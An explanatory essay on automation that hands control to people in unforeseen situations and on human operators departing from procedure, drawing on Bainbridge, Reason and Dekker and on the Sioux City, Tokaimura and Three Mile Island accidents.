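# Automation that lowers its own level in unforeseen situations, and operators who depart from procedure to keep a system safe

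## Levels of automation, procedures and departures from them

Automation is machinery or software that does all or part of a job that a person used to do. Aircraft, nuclear power stations and driverless cars all depend on it, but they still involve people. Pilots supervise the autopilot, operators monitor the reactor, and remote staff give guidance to cars that are stuck. Designers of these systems have to decide what happens in a situation that nobody planned for. One option is for the automation to do less. A person then takes over part of its work and, to keep the system safe, can do things that no manual prescribes.

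That answer assumes, without certainty, that the automation will give up control in time and in an orderly way, and that operators will do better by departing from procedure than by following it. A respectable engineering argument supports this answer but leaves much unresolved.

### Rigid automation and flexible autonomy

Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, treats automation and procedures as two forms of the same thing. Engineers who know a field well can write down what to do in it, either as software, which automates a machine, or as crew procedures, which Boy calls the automation of people. Both work within a "validity space", the range of situations that their writers knew or expected. Boy argues that their rigidity soon leads to instability outside this space, and people have to solve the problem themselves.

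If this is right, the manual may well fail in a situation where the software fails, and a crew that switches off the autopilot only to follow a checklist may gain nothing. This is why a lower level of automation is paired with a departure from procedure. The two don't always go together, though, because a manual can include a page on the failure of the automation itself, and then the crew's best move is to find that page.

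Boy's remedy is "flexible autonomy", in which tasks move between people and machines as the situation changes instead of staying where the designer put them. But the more autonomous the people and machines become, the more rules they need for coordinating with each other. People also need knowledge, know-how and support from their equipment and organisation to solve problems. Boy's case is conceptual and draws on aerospace experience. It does not establish how often people outside the validity space do better than the rules would have.

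Unforeseen situations will almost certainly arise. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes how a construction worker with a mechanical digger cut the power to New York's approach-radar centre. The council doubted that any reliability analyst could have foreseen this. It also thought that controllers could clearly outperform the automation of the time at problems that call for creativity or knowledge from distant fields, provided they had accurate information that stayed in view.

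### Ten levels and four functions

Describing automation as "doing less" requires a scale of how much it does. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale in 1978, and the council's version of it follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
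| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help |

At level 7 the person loses the veto. From level 8 upwards the person may not know what the machine has done, and must find out before taking over. The council meant the levels as rough, relative descriptions, so a drop of two levels is not necessarily twice as large as a drop of one.

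The scale describes decisions, but a machine can sense a lot and decide very little. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each function can have its own level of automation.

A car navigation app acquires the car's position and traffic reports and calculates arrival times without help, so the first two functions are highly automated. For the decision, the app is at level 3 if it shows three routes, level 4 if it shows one, and level 6 if it switches to a faster route unless the driver declines within a few seconds. Carrying out the decision remains manual, since the driver steers. When automation fails in one function, the others can keep running on bad data. For example, if the app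 loses the satellite signal in a tunnel, only the first function fails, but the app may go on calculating and advising from an old position.

The council also recommended lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertain outcomes and higher risk. A computer may pass an aircraft from one controller to the next, because that task is predictable. An instruction to a pilot is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The recommendation sets a maximum level of automation for each kind of task. Automation that reduces its own level in an unforeseen situation would apply the same principle from minute to minute, which requires some measure of its own uncertainty.

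Researchers disagree about how much these scales predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained artificial situations towards the problems of real operating environments. The levels are still useful as a vocabulary, but less reliable for predicting how a crew will cope.

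### Who changes the level, and how

The operator chooses the level of automation in adaptable automation, while in adaptive automation the machine changes it in response to the surroundings or the operator's condition or performance. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes a mixed arrangement in which the operator and the computer each suggest changes and approve the other's.

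*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) gives a common reason for not leaving the choice to the operator: people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. The alarm it proposes for construction sites would lower its alert threshold, and so warn more often, when brain recordings suggest that the operator is missing hazards.

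In the reversion discussed here, by contrast, the system changes to a lower level of automation because the machine is in difficulty, whether or not the operator has capacity to spare. An unforeseen situation can easily overload both at once.

It also matters whether the automation's withdrawal was planned. In a planned reversion, the designers have chosen what triggers it, how the operator is alerted and what state the system is left in. In a sudden failure, the automation stops or goes wrong without any of these. The operator has to take over in both cases, but starts out knowing far less after a sudden failure.

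A failure that stays hidden may be worse than either. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explains that an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it. The readings stay near normal while the fault grows, and the trend shows only when it is beyond control. She wanted the automation to also monitor the variables for unusual changes. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously," because a gradual decline in performance, which textbooks listed as a human strength, is a defect in a machine that someone has to supervise.

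### Following rules and breaking them

A prescribed procedure is a written or trained sequence of actions that an organisation expects the operator to follow. A deviation is any departure from it, deliberate or not. An error is a failure the person did not intend, such as a forgotten step or a plan based on a false belief. A violation is a deliberate deviation, whether it helps or harms.

Departures from procedure are ordinary. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that "work-as-imagined", the job as rule-writers and managers picture it, always differs from "work-as-done". They add that in non-standard situations, departing from procedure can be safer than following it, if only because nobody has written a suitable procedure. They base this claim on earlier studies rather than their own data, and it does not establish how often departing is safer.

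In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), the psychologist James Reason observes that each accident tends to lead to a new prohibition. Over the years, the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the range of actions the job requires may not. British Rail, for example, forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some shackles were too short to reach except when the buffers compressed, so the only immediate way to couple those wagons was to break the rule. Shunters died between the buffers every year. Reason comments that the violation itself need not be fatal, but an error made during it may be.

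People also seem to use written procedures less when they have to solve problems, as they do in unforeseen situations. Reason reports a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. Procedure use was 80 per cent for safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, but only 30 per cent of respondents said they used procedures while solving problems.

Reason's main point is that whether compliance or violation is good depends on whether the rule suits the situation. He lists twelve varieties of behaviour, which reduce to four if we ignore differences of motive and leave out cases where no rule exists and people must improvise.

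| | The rule suits the situation | The rule does not suit the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | Correct compliance: drivers wait at a temporary red light beside road works | Mistaken compliance: workers on the Piper Alpha platform gather where the emergency plan sends them, and most of them die |
| **Not followed** | Mistaken circumvention: operators at Chernobyl shut down safety systems to complete a test | Correct violation: divers on Piper Alpha climb down to the bottom of the platform and reach a rescue boat |

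A gas line exploded on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform on 6 July 1988. The emergency plan sent everyone to the galley area near the top of the platform, in the path of a fireball that erupted more than an hour later. Both entries in the right-hand column come from this event.

The two entries in the bottom row can look much the same to the people involved. The Chernobyl operators and the Piper Alpha divers both set aside an instruction to get something done. Reason distinguishes them by how accurately people perceive the hazard, and the Chernobyl operators acted in apparent ignorance of the reactor's basic physics. He does not put all the blame on them, because their orders made violations inevitable. He concedes that in military history, usually only the outcome of the battle settles whether a deviation was correct. But labelling violations by their results makes it circular to conclude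 that the good ones end well. "Safe violations", Denis Besnard and David Greathead's term for violations that improve safety, should therefore also be judged by what people knew when they acted.

Reason estimates that the very best trouble-shooters get it right about half the time when they improvise, though he offers this only as an impression.

### Bainbridge's irony

A designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice include the rare, hard cases. The automation also removes the daily practice through which people learn to handle those cases. This is the best known of Bainbridge's ironies, and it is a direct reason to doubt that people will rescue the system.

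She explains that manual skill decays without use, especially the sense of when and how far to move a control. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore make the process oscillate when taking over, and then struggle to tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. Yet something is probably wrong with the process when the operator takes over, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, contains a similar warning that less active involvement may slow responses in an emergency and, in the long term, lead to a loss of knowledge or skills.

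Procedures cannot cover every possibility, so organisations rely on operators to notice and fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Simulators help operators practise skills and prepare for known faults, but they cannot reproduce unknown ones, so she concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on training.

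### Four questions for every case

Whether a person can rescue a system after a reversion depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Did the automation recognise that the situation was beyond it? The National Research Council mentions two aids to this: comparing sensors with one another, and attaching a degree of confidence to the information displayed. A comparison exposes one sensor that disagrees with the rest. It may not expose several that are wrong together.

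2. Did the automation hand over in a usable state? A handover includes the time and information that a person needs to take up the task, as well as the controls. Bainbridge worried about operators who learn to work from computer-generated displays and then lose those displays in the emergency.

3. Did the people understand the situation well enough to depart from the procedure? They need a sound mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and what state it is in. Reason thinks that the best improvisers prepare by running accidents through their imagination beforehand, and he credits the recovery of the Apollo 13 spacecraft largely to somebody who had tried unlikely combinations of failures on a simulator.

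4. Was there time? Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Aircraft allow less. Boy describes layers of cockpit automation that respond on different timescales: about a minute for navigation, 15 seconds for guidance and half a second for basic control of the aircraft, so a pilot's margin depends on which layer has dropped out. If a process allows several minutes, Bainbridge thought, people can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it allows less, drilled responses may buy some time. If it can fail within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and where engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she held that they should not build the process at all.

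## Sioux City and Tokaimura: two departures from procedure with opposite results

In 2003, Besnard and Greathead based their idea of the safe violation on two accidents. In July 1989, the crew of a crippled airliner steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, using a method that was not in any manual, and most of the people on board survived. In September 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, took a shortcut without regulatory approval, and two of them died. Besnard and Greathead argued that a violation alone is a poor indicator of whether a system has become less safe. In their view, the accuracy of the operators' mental model is key, because it allows some violations to improve safety in an emergency.

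Both accidents bear on whether people who set aside the usual way of working understand the situation well enough to find a better one. Neither involved automation that lowered its own level. On the airliner, the machinery that moved the control surfaces broke, and at Tokaimura, the workers poured liquid by hand.

### United Airlines flight 232

The DC-10 has an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. Its pilots move the control surfaces through hydraulic systems, in which pumps push fluid under pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes three such systems, each powered by a different engine and backed by reserve pumps. One intact system was enough to fly and land. The designers provided no way to move the surfaces by hand if all three failed.

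On 19 July 1989, just over an hour after flight 232 left Denver, the fan disk of the tail engine broke apart at 37,000 feet. A fatigue crack had been growing in the disk since early in its 17 years of service. Fragments cut the lines of two hydraulic systems, and the break-up tore away parts of the third, whose pumps were mounted on the engine. The three systems had separate pumps and fluid, but they all ran through the tail, so a single event there could disable all three.

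The autopilot was on when the engine failed. The flight engineer was working through the shutdown checklist when he saw that hydraulic pressure and quantity were at zero. The first officer reported that he could not control the aircraft, which had begun a descending turn to the right. The captain tried and got no response either. He then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level.

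The failure was obvious, as Bainbridge wanted failures to be, and the crew quickly found that they could still roll the aircraft with thrust. But the aircraft was barely controllable when they took it over.

Engines are a poor substitute for control surfaces. More thrust on one side swings the nose sideways. Because the wings are swept and angled upward, this makes the aircraft roll, and the roll turns it. Height is harder to control. With its tail surfaces stuck, an aircraft tends to settle at one speed, where lift balances weight. If it flies more slowly than that, it sinks, gains speed, overshoots, climbs, slows down and sinks again. This cycle, called a phugoid, takes about a minute on a large jet. Pilots with a working elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, damp it out without noticing. The crew of flight 232 could damp it only with small, well-timed changes of thrust,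 which might take 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect. They also had to steer with the same two throttles, and the damaged aircraft kept turning right.

Thirteen minutes after the engine failed, a United DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit to help. The captain sent him back to inspect the wings through the cabin windows, then put him in charge of the throttles. The instructor worked one throttle with each hand because the two remaining engines needed different settings. The captain and first officer worked the flight controls. The flight engineer dumped fuel, talked to the airline's maintenance base and went to look at the tail.

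Crews do not normally share out the work like this. The NTSB saw this division of work as evidence for the value of cockpit resource management, which trains crews to share information and tasks. United had run this training for a decade. It was general, like the strategies Bainbridge recommended for extreme situations.

The aircraft reached Sioux City 44 minutes after the engine failure. It was lined up with a closed runway, which the captain accepted because left turns were difficult. With the flaps retracted, it came in at about 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the right wing dropped, and its tip struck first. The aircraft rolled over, broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the crash and another passenger died 31 days later. The other 184 survived.

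### A failure without a procedure

The manufacturer, the FAA and United had considered a total hydraulic failure too remote to need a procedure. The Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told* reported that United's head of operations said that week that the crew had no training for it because it seemed "extremely unlikely". The closest failure they had practised was the loss of two of the three hydraulic systems.

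Airliners had lost hydraulic systems before flight 232, so the loss of its controls was unforeseen only in the sense that nobody had prepared a crew for it. The NTSB's review of earlier accidents includes a Boeing 747 that lost all four hydraulic systems over Japan in 1985. Its crew also tried to steer with the engines, and more than 500 people died. In 1981, the fan of a Lockheed L-1011's tail engine broke loose over New Jersey and disabled three of the plane's four hydraulic systems.

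It is also hard to say which rule the crew broke. They followed the procedures that did apply, including the engine shutdown checklist and the alternate method of lowering the landing gear. They also deployed the generator that drives an emergency hydraulic pump, but it had no effect. The air traffic controller had cleared them to land on any runway. The NTSB called the captain's decision to accept the instructor's help "positive and appropriate". The crew mostly improvised where no procedure existed, which Reason distinguishes from violation. The label "safe violation" fits only if it also covers departures from the normal way of flying a DC-10 and dividing the work.

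This weakens the case as evidence about violations. Flight 232 shows that skilled people can do well when the manual doesn't cover their situation, but not that they do well when they overrule its instructions.

After the accident, the NTSB had DC-10 line captains, instructors and test pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator programmed to match the flight recorder's data, to find out whether crews could learn to do it. The pilots could control speed, direction, touchdown point, attitude or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped and that, although the aircraft was flyable, nobody could have landed it successfully on a runway. It judged that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

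The survival figures therefore reflect both skill and chance. The crew's skill brought an aircraft without flight controls to an airport where rescuers were waiting. Close to the ground, much depended on where the aircraft happened to be in the phugoid cycle. Preparation by others also helped. The airport had held a mass-casualty exercise in 1987, and rescue workers said their training had been a tremendous asset.

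*Human compensations for undependable systems* (Besnard and Baxter, 2003) argues that partly automated systems often deliver an acceptable service only because people compensate for poor design. Flight 232 is an extreme example. An organisation may come to count on such rescues, and *The dark knights* (2024), an article about airline captains, describes how reliance on resilience becomes normal. After Sioux City, the FAA instead ordered changes to the DC-10's hydraulics, and the manufacturer fitted a shutoff valve to every MD-11, the successor model. The manufacturer also sent DC-10 operators advice based on the simulator trials.

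### The fuel plant at Tokaimura

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If enough neutrons do so before they escape, the reaction sustains itself, a condition called criticality. A larger mass of uranium makes criticality more likely. The shape of the container also matters, because neutrons escape through the surface. A tall, narrow column has more surface for its volume than a squat tank, so it loses more neutrons. Water also makes criticality more likely, because it slows neutrons to speeds at which they split uranium more readily and, when it surrounds a tank, reflects some of them back inside.

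The company JCO ran a small plant at Tokaimura that made fuel for research reactors. In 1999 it had an order for a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent uranium-235. Its workers usually handled uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent.

For this order, the licence limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium. Workers had to dissolve the uranium powder in nitric acid in a special vessel, transfer the solution to narrow storage columns and fill the product bottles from there. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, the plant relied on limits to mass and volume and on the design of the process to prevent criticality. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *taking toll at tokai mura*, the dissolving and storage vessels had shapes that ruled out criticality, but a third vessel, the precipitation tank, did not. A safe shape protects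 workers even if they lose count of the batches. In the precipitation tank, only the limits on mass and concentration could prevent a chain reaction.

JCO and its workers abandoned the licensed process in stages. The NRC (2000), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the Japanese investigations and described the sequence:

1. Workers began to deviate from the approved procedure several years before anyone at JCO wrote the changes down.
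2. The company then produced a second procedure of its own, in which workers dissolved the powder in ten-litre steel buckets. This saved about an hour. The manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved it without a review by the safety management division. Company spokesmen told the media that JCO had not submitted it to the regulator because it knew the regulator would refuse.
3. The operators departed from the second procedure too. Instead of using the storage columns, they poured the solution into the precipitation tank.

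Gill (2022) explains in *The development of safety culture in the nuclear industry* that they took the last step because the product containers were difficult to fit under the storage vessel's outlet, and the tank made the job easier and faster. The outlet was only about ten centimetres above the floor. *The Human Contribution* classes this kind of corner-cutting as routine violation. But a worker who used the buckets was obeying the company while breaking the terms of its licence, so whether an action counted as a violation depended on whose procedure it was judged against.

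Three operators dissolved four batches on 29 September and poured them into the tank. They added two more the next morning. At about 10:35, one man was holding a funnel while another poured in the seventh batch. When they had almost finished, the solution became critical and the radiation alarms sounded.

By then the tank held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit, in roughly 45 litres of solution. The same solution would have been far from critical in the storage columns. The operators had already exceeded the limit the previous day, with the second batch, with no effect that they could notice.

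After an initial burst, the chain reaction continued for about 20 hours. Teams of workers took short turns opening the pipes of the tank's water jacket to drain it, which would let more neutrons escape. They forced out the remaining water with argon gas, and the reaction ended. They then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to stop it restarting. The man who had held the funnel died after 82 days, and the man who had poured died after 210. The third operator, who had been at a desk a few metres away, survived.

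The NRC found that two of the three operators had never run this process and that the third had only a few months' experience of it. The company had not made this fuel for about three years, had recently laid off a third of its workforce, and gave operators no specific training in criticality. The NRC thought the operators would probably not have taken the shortcuts if they had understood how the safety limits for 18.8 per cent uranium differed from those for their usual material.

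That judgement supports Besnard and Greathead, but the three operators were not alone in their false belief. The licensing review had found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". The plant therefore had only ordinary radiation alarms and no criticality alarm, and the responders were at first unsure what had happened. The NRC lists inadequate training, poor regulatory oversight and the lack of a safety culture as root causes. The accident might have been prevented if the operators had had an accurate mental model, or if the second procedure had been given a safety review that also covered what people actually did.

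### How far the mental model explains the difference

The two cases differ in several respects besides what the operators understood.

| | Flight 232 | Tokaimura |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | Useless, because the controls no longer worked | Available and safe, but slower |
| Motive for departing from it | Survival | Saving time and effort |
| Signs of a mistake | The aircraft's motion, often in time for a correction | None before the chain reaction |
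| Operators' understanding | Good on what had failed, uncertain about what would work | No grasp of how close the tank was to criticality |
| Time to think | 44 minutes under heavy workload | Two working days, until criticality left no time at all |

The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the contrast in results came from the mental model. Whether a safe alternative existed may matter just as much. The workers at Tokaimura could have done the job safely, so even a well-informed shortcut would have added some risk. On flight 232, almost any plausible attempt at control was better than none.

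A good mental model does not guarantee a good result either. The crew over Japan in 1985 had apparently also realised that thrust could steer an aircraft without hydraulics, but most of their passengers died. The comparison with Sioux City is loose because the damage and terrain were different. In the simulator trials, however, pilots who knew exactly what had failed still could not land reliably.

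The Sioux City crew did not fully understand the state of their aircraft. They sent people to look out of the windows because they did not know how badly it was damaged. At one point the captain told his colleagues that they would not reach the runway. He also gave the throttles to the instructor so that he and the first officer could work the flight controls, although the flight recorder shows no powered movement of the control surfaces after the first minute or so. But the crew correctly understood that the hydraulics were gone and that thrust affected the aircraft's path after a delay.

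Other people can judge the accuracy of an operator's mental model before the outcome is known only if they have the relevant knowledge. The physics involved at Tokaimura was decades old, and a criticality specialist who asked the operators why the storage columns were narrow could have discovered the gap in their understanding in a minute. Flight 232 had no such specialist to consult. United's maintenance base had no instructions to offer beyond what the crew already knew, and the airline's engineers were still assembling when the aircraft was down to 9,000 feet. The crew could test an idea only by moving a throttle and watching how the aircraft responded.

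This seriously limits the thesis. An outsider can check an operator's mental model most easily when experts already understand the situation, and in that case the experts could often have written a suitable procedure. In a situation that nobody foresaw, there may be no better model to compare it with, and people may then credit operators with understanding the system simply because they survived.

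A more practical test is whether operators take small steps whose effects they can see and reverse. The captain's first reduction of thrust was a small step with a visible result, and he could reverse it if it made matters worse. The operators at Tokaimura took a series of steps whose risk grew without any visible sign, and the last step was irreversible. An observer could have recognised this difference before knowing either outcome. Small trials are not always possible. Flight 232's final approach allowed none, because a correction in the last 20 to 40 seconds came too late to take full effect.

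Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, reach a compatible conclusion from 14 accidents, including flight 232, in which flight crews prevented the worst outcome. The pilots recognised when and how to deviate from checklists, and solved new problems through trial and error. But the researchers chose only accidents with this outcome, so their sample cannot show how often pilots try something similar and fail. They call for data on how crews adapt in everyday operations.

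### Failing to adapt and adapting wrongly

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, explains why neither giving operators more freedom nor enforcing the rules more strictly is enough. A manager might favor the first policy after studying only flight 232, or the second after studying only Tokaimura.

Dekker describes two models of how procedures relate to safety. In the first, a procedure is the best-thought-out way to do a job, and therefore the safest. Following it mostly means matching a situation to an instruction, and safety improves when people know the procedures and obey them. Dekker mentions Tokaimura among the accidents that have encouraged this view.

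He has several objections to it. Investigators often find violations before an accident, but there may be just as many before an uneventful day, so the finding explains little. Workers who follow every rule can bring their workplace to a halt, and unions use this as a form of protest. Naval aircraft carriers have a remarkable safety record although their crews write down little of how they work. Following rules can also be fatal. The firefighters who died at Mann Gulch in the United States in 1949 were the ones who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required, while they tried to escape.

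In Dekker's second model, a procedure is a resource that people use with judgement, because it cannot specify every circumstance in which it applies. His example is the checklist pilots complete before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear, and a computer could do them. Yet when he wrote, no airliner had a fully automated version, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities. In this model, safety comes from skill in judging when and how to adapt the procedure.

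An unexpected situation puts the operator in what Dekker calls a double bind. Operators who stick to a procedure that no longer fits may cause an accident and be blamed for inflexibility, but those who adapt it without full knowledge may also cause one and be blamed for disobedience.

Dekker illustrates this with an airliner that crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After the pilots noticed smoke, the co-pilot suggested descending rapidly and starting to dump fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast and wanted to complete the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread until the aircraft was uncontrollable. Dekker treats this as a failure to adapt, but stresses that the crew did not know how serious the fire was or how much time they had. He does not establish that a faster descent would have saved them, so the example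 is better evidence that the dilemma exists than of how to resolve it.

Pressure to comply makes people demand stronger evidence before they depart from a procedure. An emergency may not leave time to gather it, so more people will adapt too late or not at all. When people have general permission to adapt, they act on weaker evidence, and more of their adaptations fail. Smoke alarms involve the same trade-off. A less sensitive alarm gives fewer false alarms but misses more fires, and a more sensitive one does the reverse. Only a better sensor reduces both errors, just as only better judgement does for operators.

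Dekker therefore asks organisations to find out how and why actual work differs from the written procedure, and to train people to judge when to adapt. JCO did neither. The NRC noted that JCO's internal audits were ineffective and that the regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992.

His argument rests on earlier case studies, and he does not measure how many accidents either policy causes or prevents. Tokaimura also suggests a stronger case for compliance than he makes. The 2.4-kilogram limit was based on physics the operators did not know, and it would have protected them whether they understood it or not. People who cannot explain what a rule is for are poorly equipped to adapt it. Training in the reasons for a rule would make people more likely to follow it when it matters and better able to recognise situations it does not fit.

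Dekker admits that it is still unclear how to teach the skill of adapting. One of his few concrete examples comes from research on airline pilots, who drop some tasks earlier than others when events overwhelm them. An airline can decide in advance which tasks its crews should drop first and train them to do so. This training prepares crews for overload without anyone having to predict its cause.

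## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: operators, automatic safety systems and procedures

Nuclear power stations have automatic safety systems that act before anyone has worked out what is wrong, so operators can cause harm by intervening as well as by doing nothing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, largely because of a rule they had learned. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an automatic system shut off the cooling of one reactor, and the operators could not tell whether it had done so.

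### Three Mile Island

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water at such high pressure that the water stays liquid far above its normal boiling point. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. The tank is connected to the rest of the cooling circuit, so operators normally used its water level to judge how much water the whole circuit contained.

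On 28 March 1979, equipment failures at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania made the pressure rise. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity.

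As the pressure dropped, pumps automatically began to inject emergency cooling water. Within minutes, the operators reduced the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Instead, much of the core was above the water for long periods. The metal cladding failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and part of the fuel melted. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

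The operators throttled the pumps because the pressuriser level was rising. With a leak at the top of the pressuriser, the level no longer meant what they thought it did:

1. Steam escaped through the open valve, so the pressure in the whole circuit fell.
2. At the lower pressure, hot water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from.
3. The steam pushed water into the pressuriser and towards the open valve. The level there rose while the total amount of water fell.

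Training had conditioned the operators to keep the pressuriser's water level within limits and to avoid "going solid", which means filling the pressuriser completely. The rule makes sense in normal operation because, without a cushion of steam, a small change in water volume can cause a damaging change in pressure. During the leak, the operators deprived the core of water by following this rule.

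Although the operators overrode a safety system, their action comes closest to mistaken compliance in Reason's scheme, because they were obeying a rule that did not suit the situation. It was also a reversion, since they took over a task from the machine. The automation had not reached its limits, because the pumps correctly responded to low pressure and could work without anyone knowing about the stuck valve.

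The operators had evidence that their picture of the plant was wrong, chiefly the falling pressure, but the control room made that evidence hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind. Some instruments went off their scales, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not explain that water would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve, a backup on the same line.

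In September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. Little harm followed because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9 per cent power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. Neither the company nor the NRC passed instructions to other plants, so the situation was new to the crew at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, the training simulator could not reproduce these conditions, and the training did not prepare operators for two independent failures at once.

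### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, plants organised their emergency procedures by event. Operators had to decide what had gone wrong, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and then open the procedure for it, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong procedure.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, so that crews start from the plant's readings. Each step lists something to check, such as whether the pressure is above a certain value, and an action to take. A second column gives the action to take if the reading is unsatisfactory. Meanwhile, a member of the crew uses short decision diagrams to monitor a few critical safety functions, such as cooling the core and removing heat from the reactor. If one of these functions is in serious danger, the crew switches to a procedure for restoring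 it, which they can follow without knowing which component has failed.

Such procedures allow a crew to reduce emergency injection only when several readings all indicate that it is safe. One of these is the subcooling margin, the difference between the water's temperature and its boiling point at the current pressure. If water in the circuit is boiling, the margin has gone. A crew following this rule at Three Mile Island would have left the pumps running, whatever the pressuriser level and whether or not anyone had found the leak.

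In Boy's terms, the new procedures have a wider validity space, because many different faults produce the same few dangers. They still depend on correct readings, and on writers who foresaw how the steps would fit together in a real emergency, where several things may go wrong and the crew's own actions change the readings.

### Simulated emergencies that went beyond the procedures

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether crews with symptom-based procedures still had to think for themselves. The NRC commissioned the study. Up to 11 crews at each of two US plants went through two emergencies on full-scale training simulators, which gave 38 runs to analyse. Some were regular shift crews, and others were made up of staff renewing their licences. A supervisor read out the procedures, two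 operators worked the controls, and most crews also had a shift supervisor and a technical adviser. The researchers filmed the runs and looked for anything the crews did that the current procedure step did not call for.

Both emergencies were designed to be difficult. In one, the reactor's high-pressure circuit leaked into a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The early symptoms resembled those of an ordinary leak inside the containment. In the other, the plant lost all the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve on the pressuriser leaked although its indicator showed it as closed. Each plant ran its own version of both emergencies.

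| Emergency | Where the procedures fell short | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden leak, first plant | One step told crews to find and isolate the leak, without saying how | Most worked out where the water was going, using diagrams and alarm printouts |
| Hidden leak, second plant | A suitable procedure existed, but the steps did not always lead to it | Some noticed that they were going round in a loop and chose another route |
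| Lost feedwater, first plant | A caution said only that crews might have to start emergency injection if conditions "degrade" | Most did not realise that they had a choice, and waited for a more explicit instruction |
| Lost feedwater, second plant | After feedwater returned, some steps would have undone the recovery | Crews skipped those steps |

The second plant's lost-feedwater emergency is the most revealing because the same kind of departure from procedure went both right and wrong. Of the ten crews, five suspected that the relief valve was leaking and closed the block valve. Three others closed the block valve when they shut the relief valve, without suspecting a leak. The remaining two never suspected the leak, and it continued.

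Once feedwater was back, the procedures returned the crews to an earlier set of steps. One of these was to close the feedwater valves they had just opened. All eight crews that got this far knew why they had opened the valves and rightly refused to close them.

Another step required emergency injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. All seven crews that reached the step had pressure below that value, but decided not to inject. They reasoned that their own recovery actions had lowered the pressure by cooling the reactor, and that injection might make them lose the feedwater again. This explanation was correct for five crews but wrong for the two with an undetected leak. One of those two started the injection later, when the subcooling margin became too small. The other had still not found the leak when the simulation ended, but four of its five members knew the scenario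 in advance and only passed readings to the supervisor, who was in effect reasoning alone.

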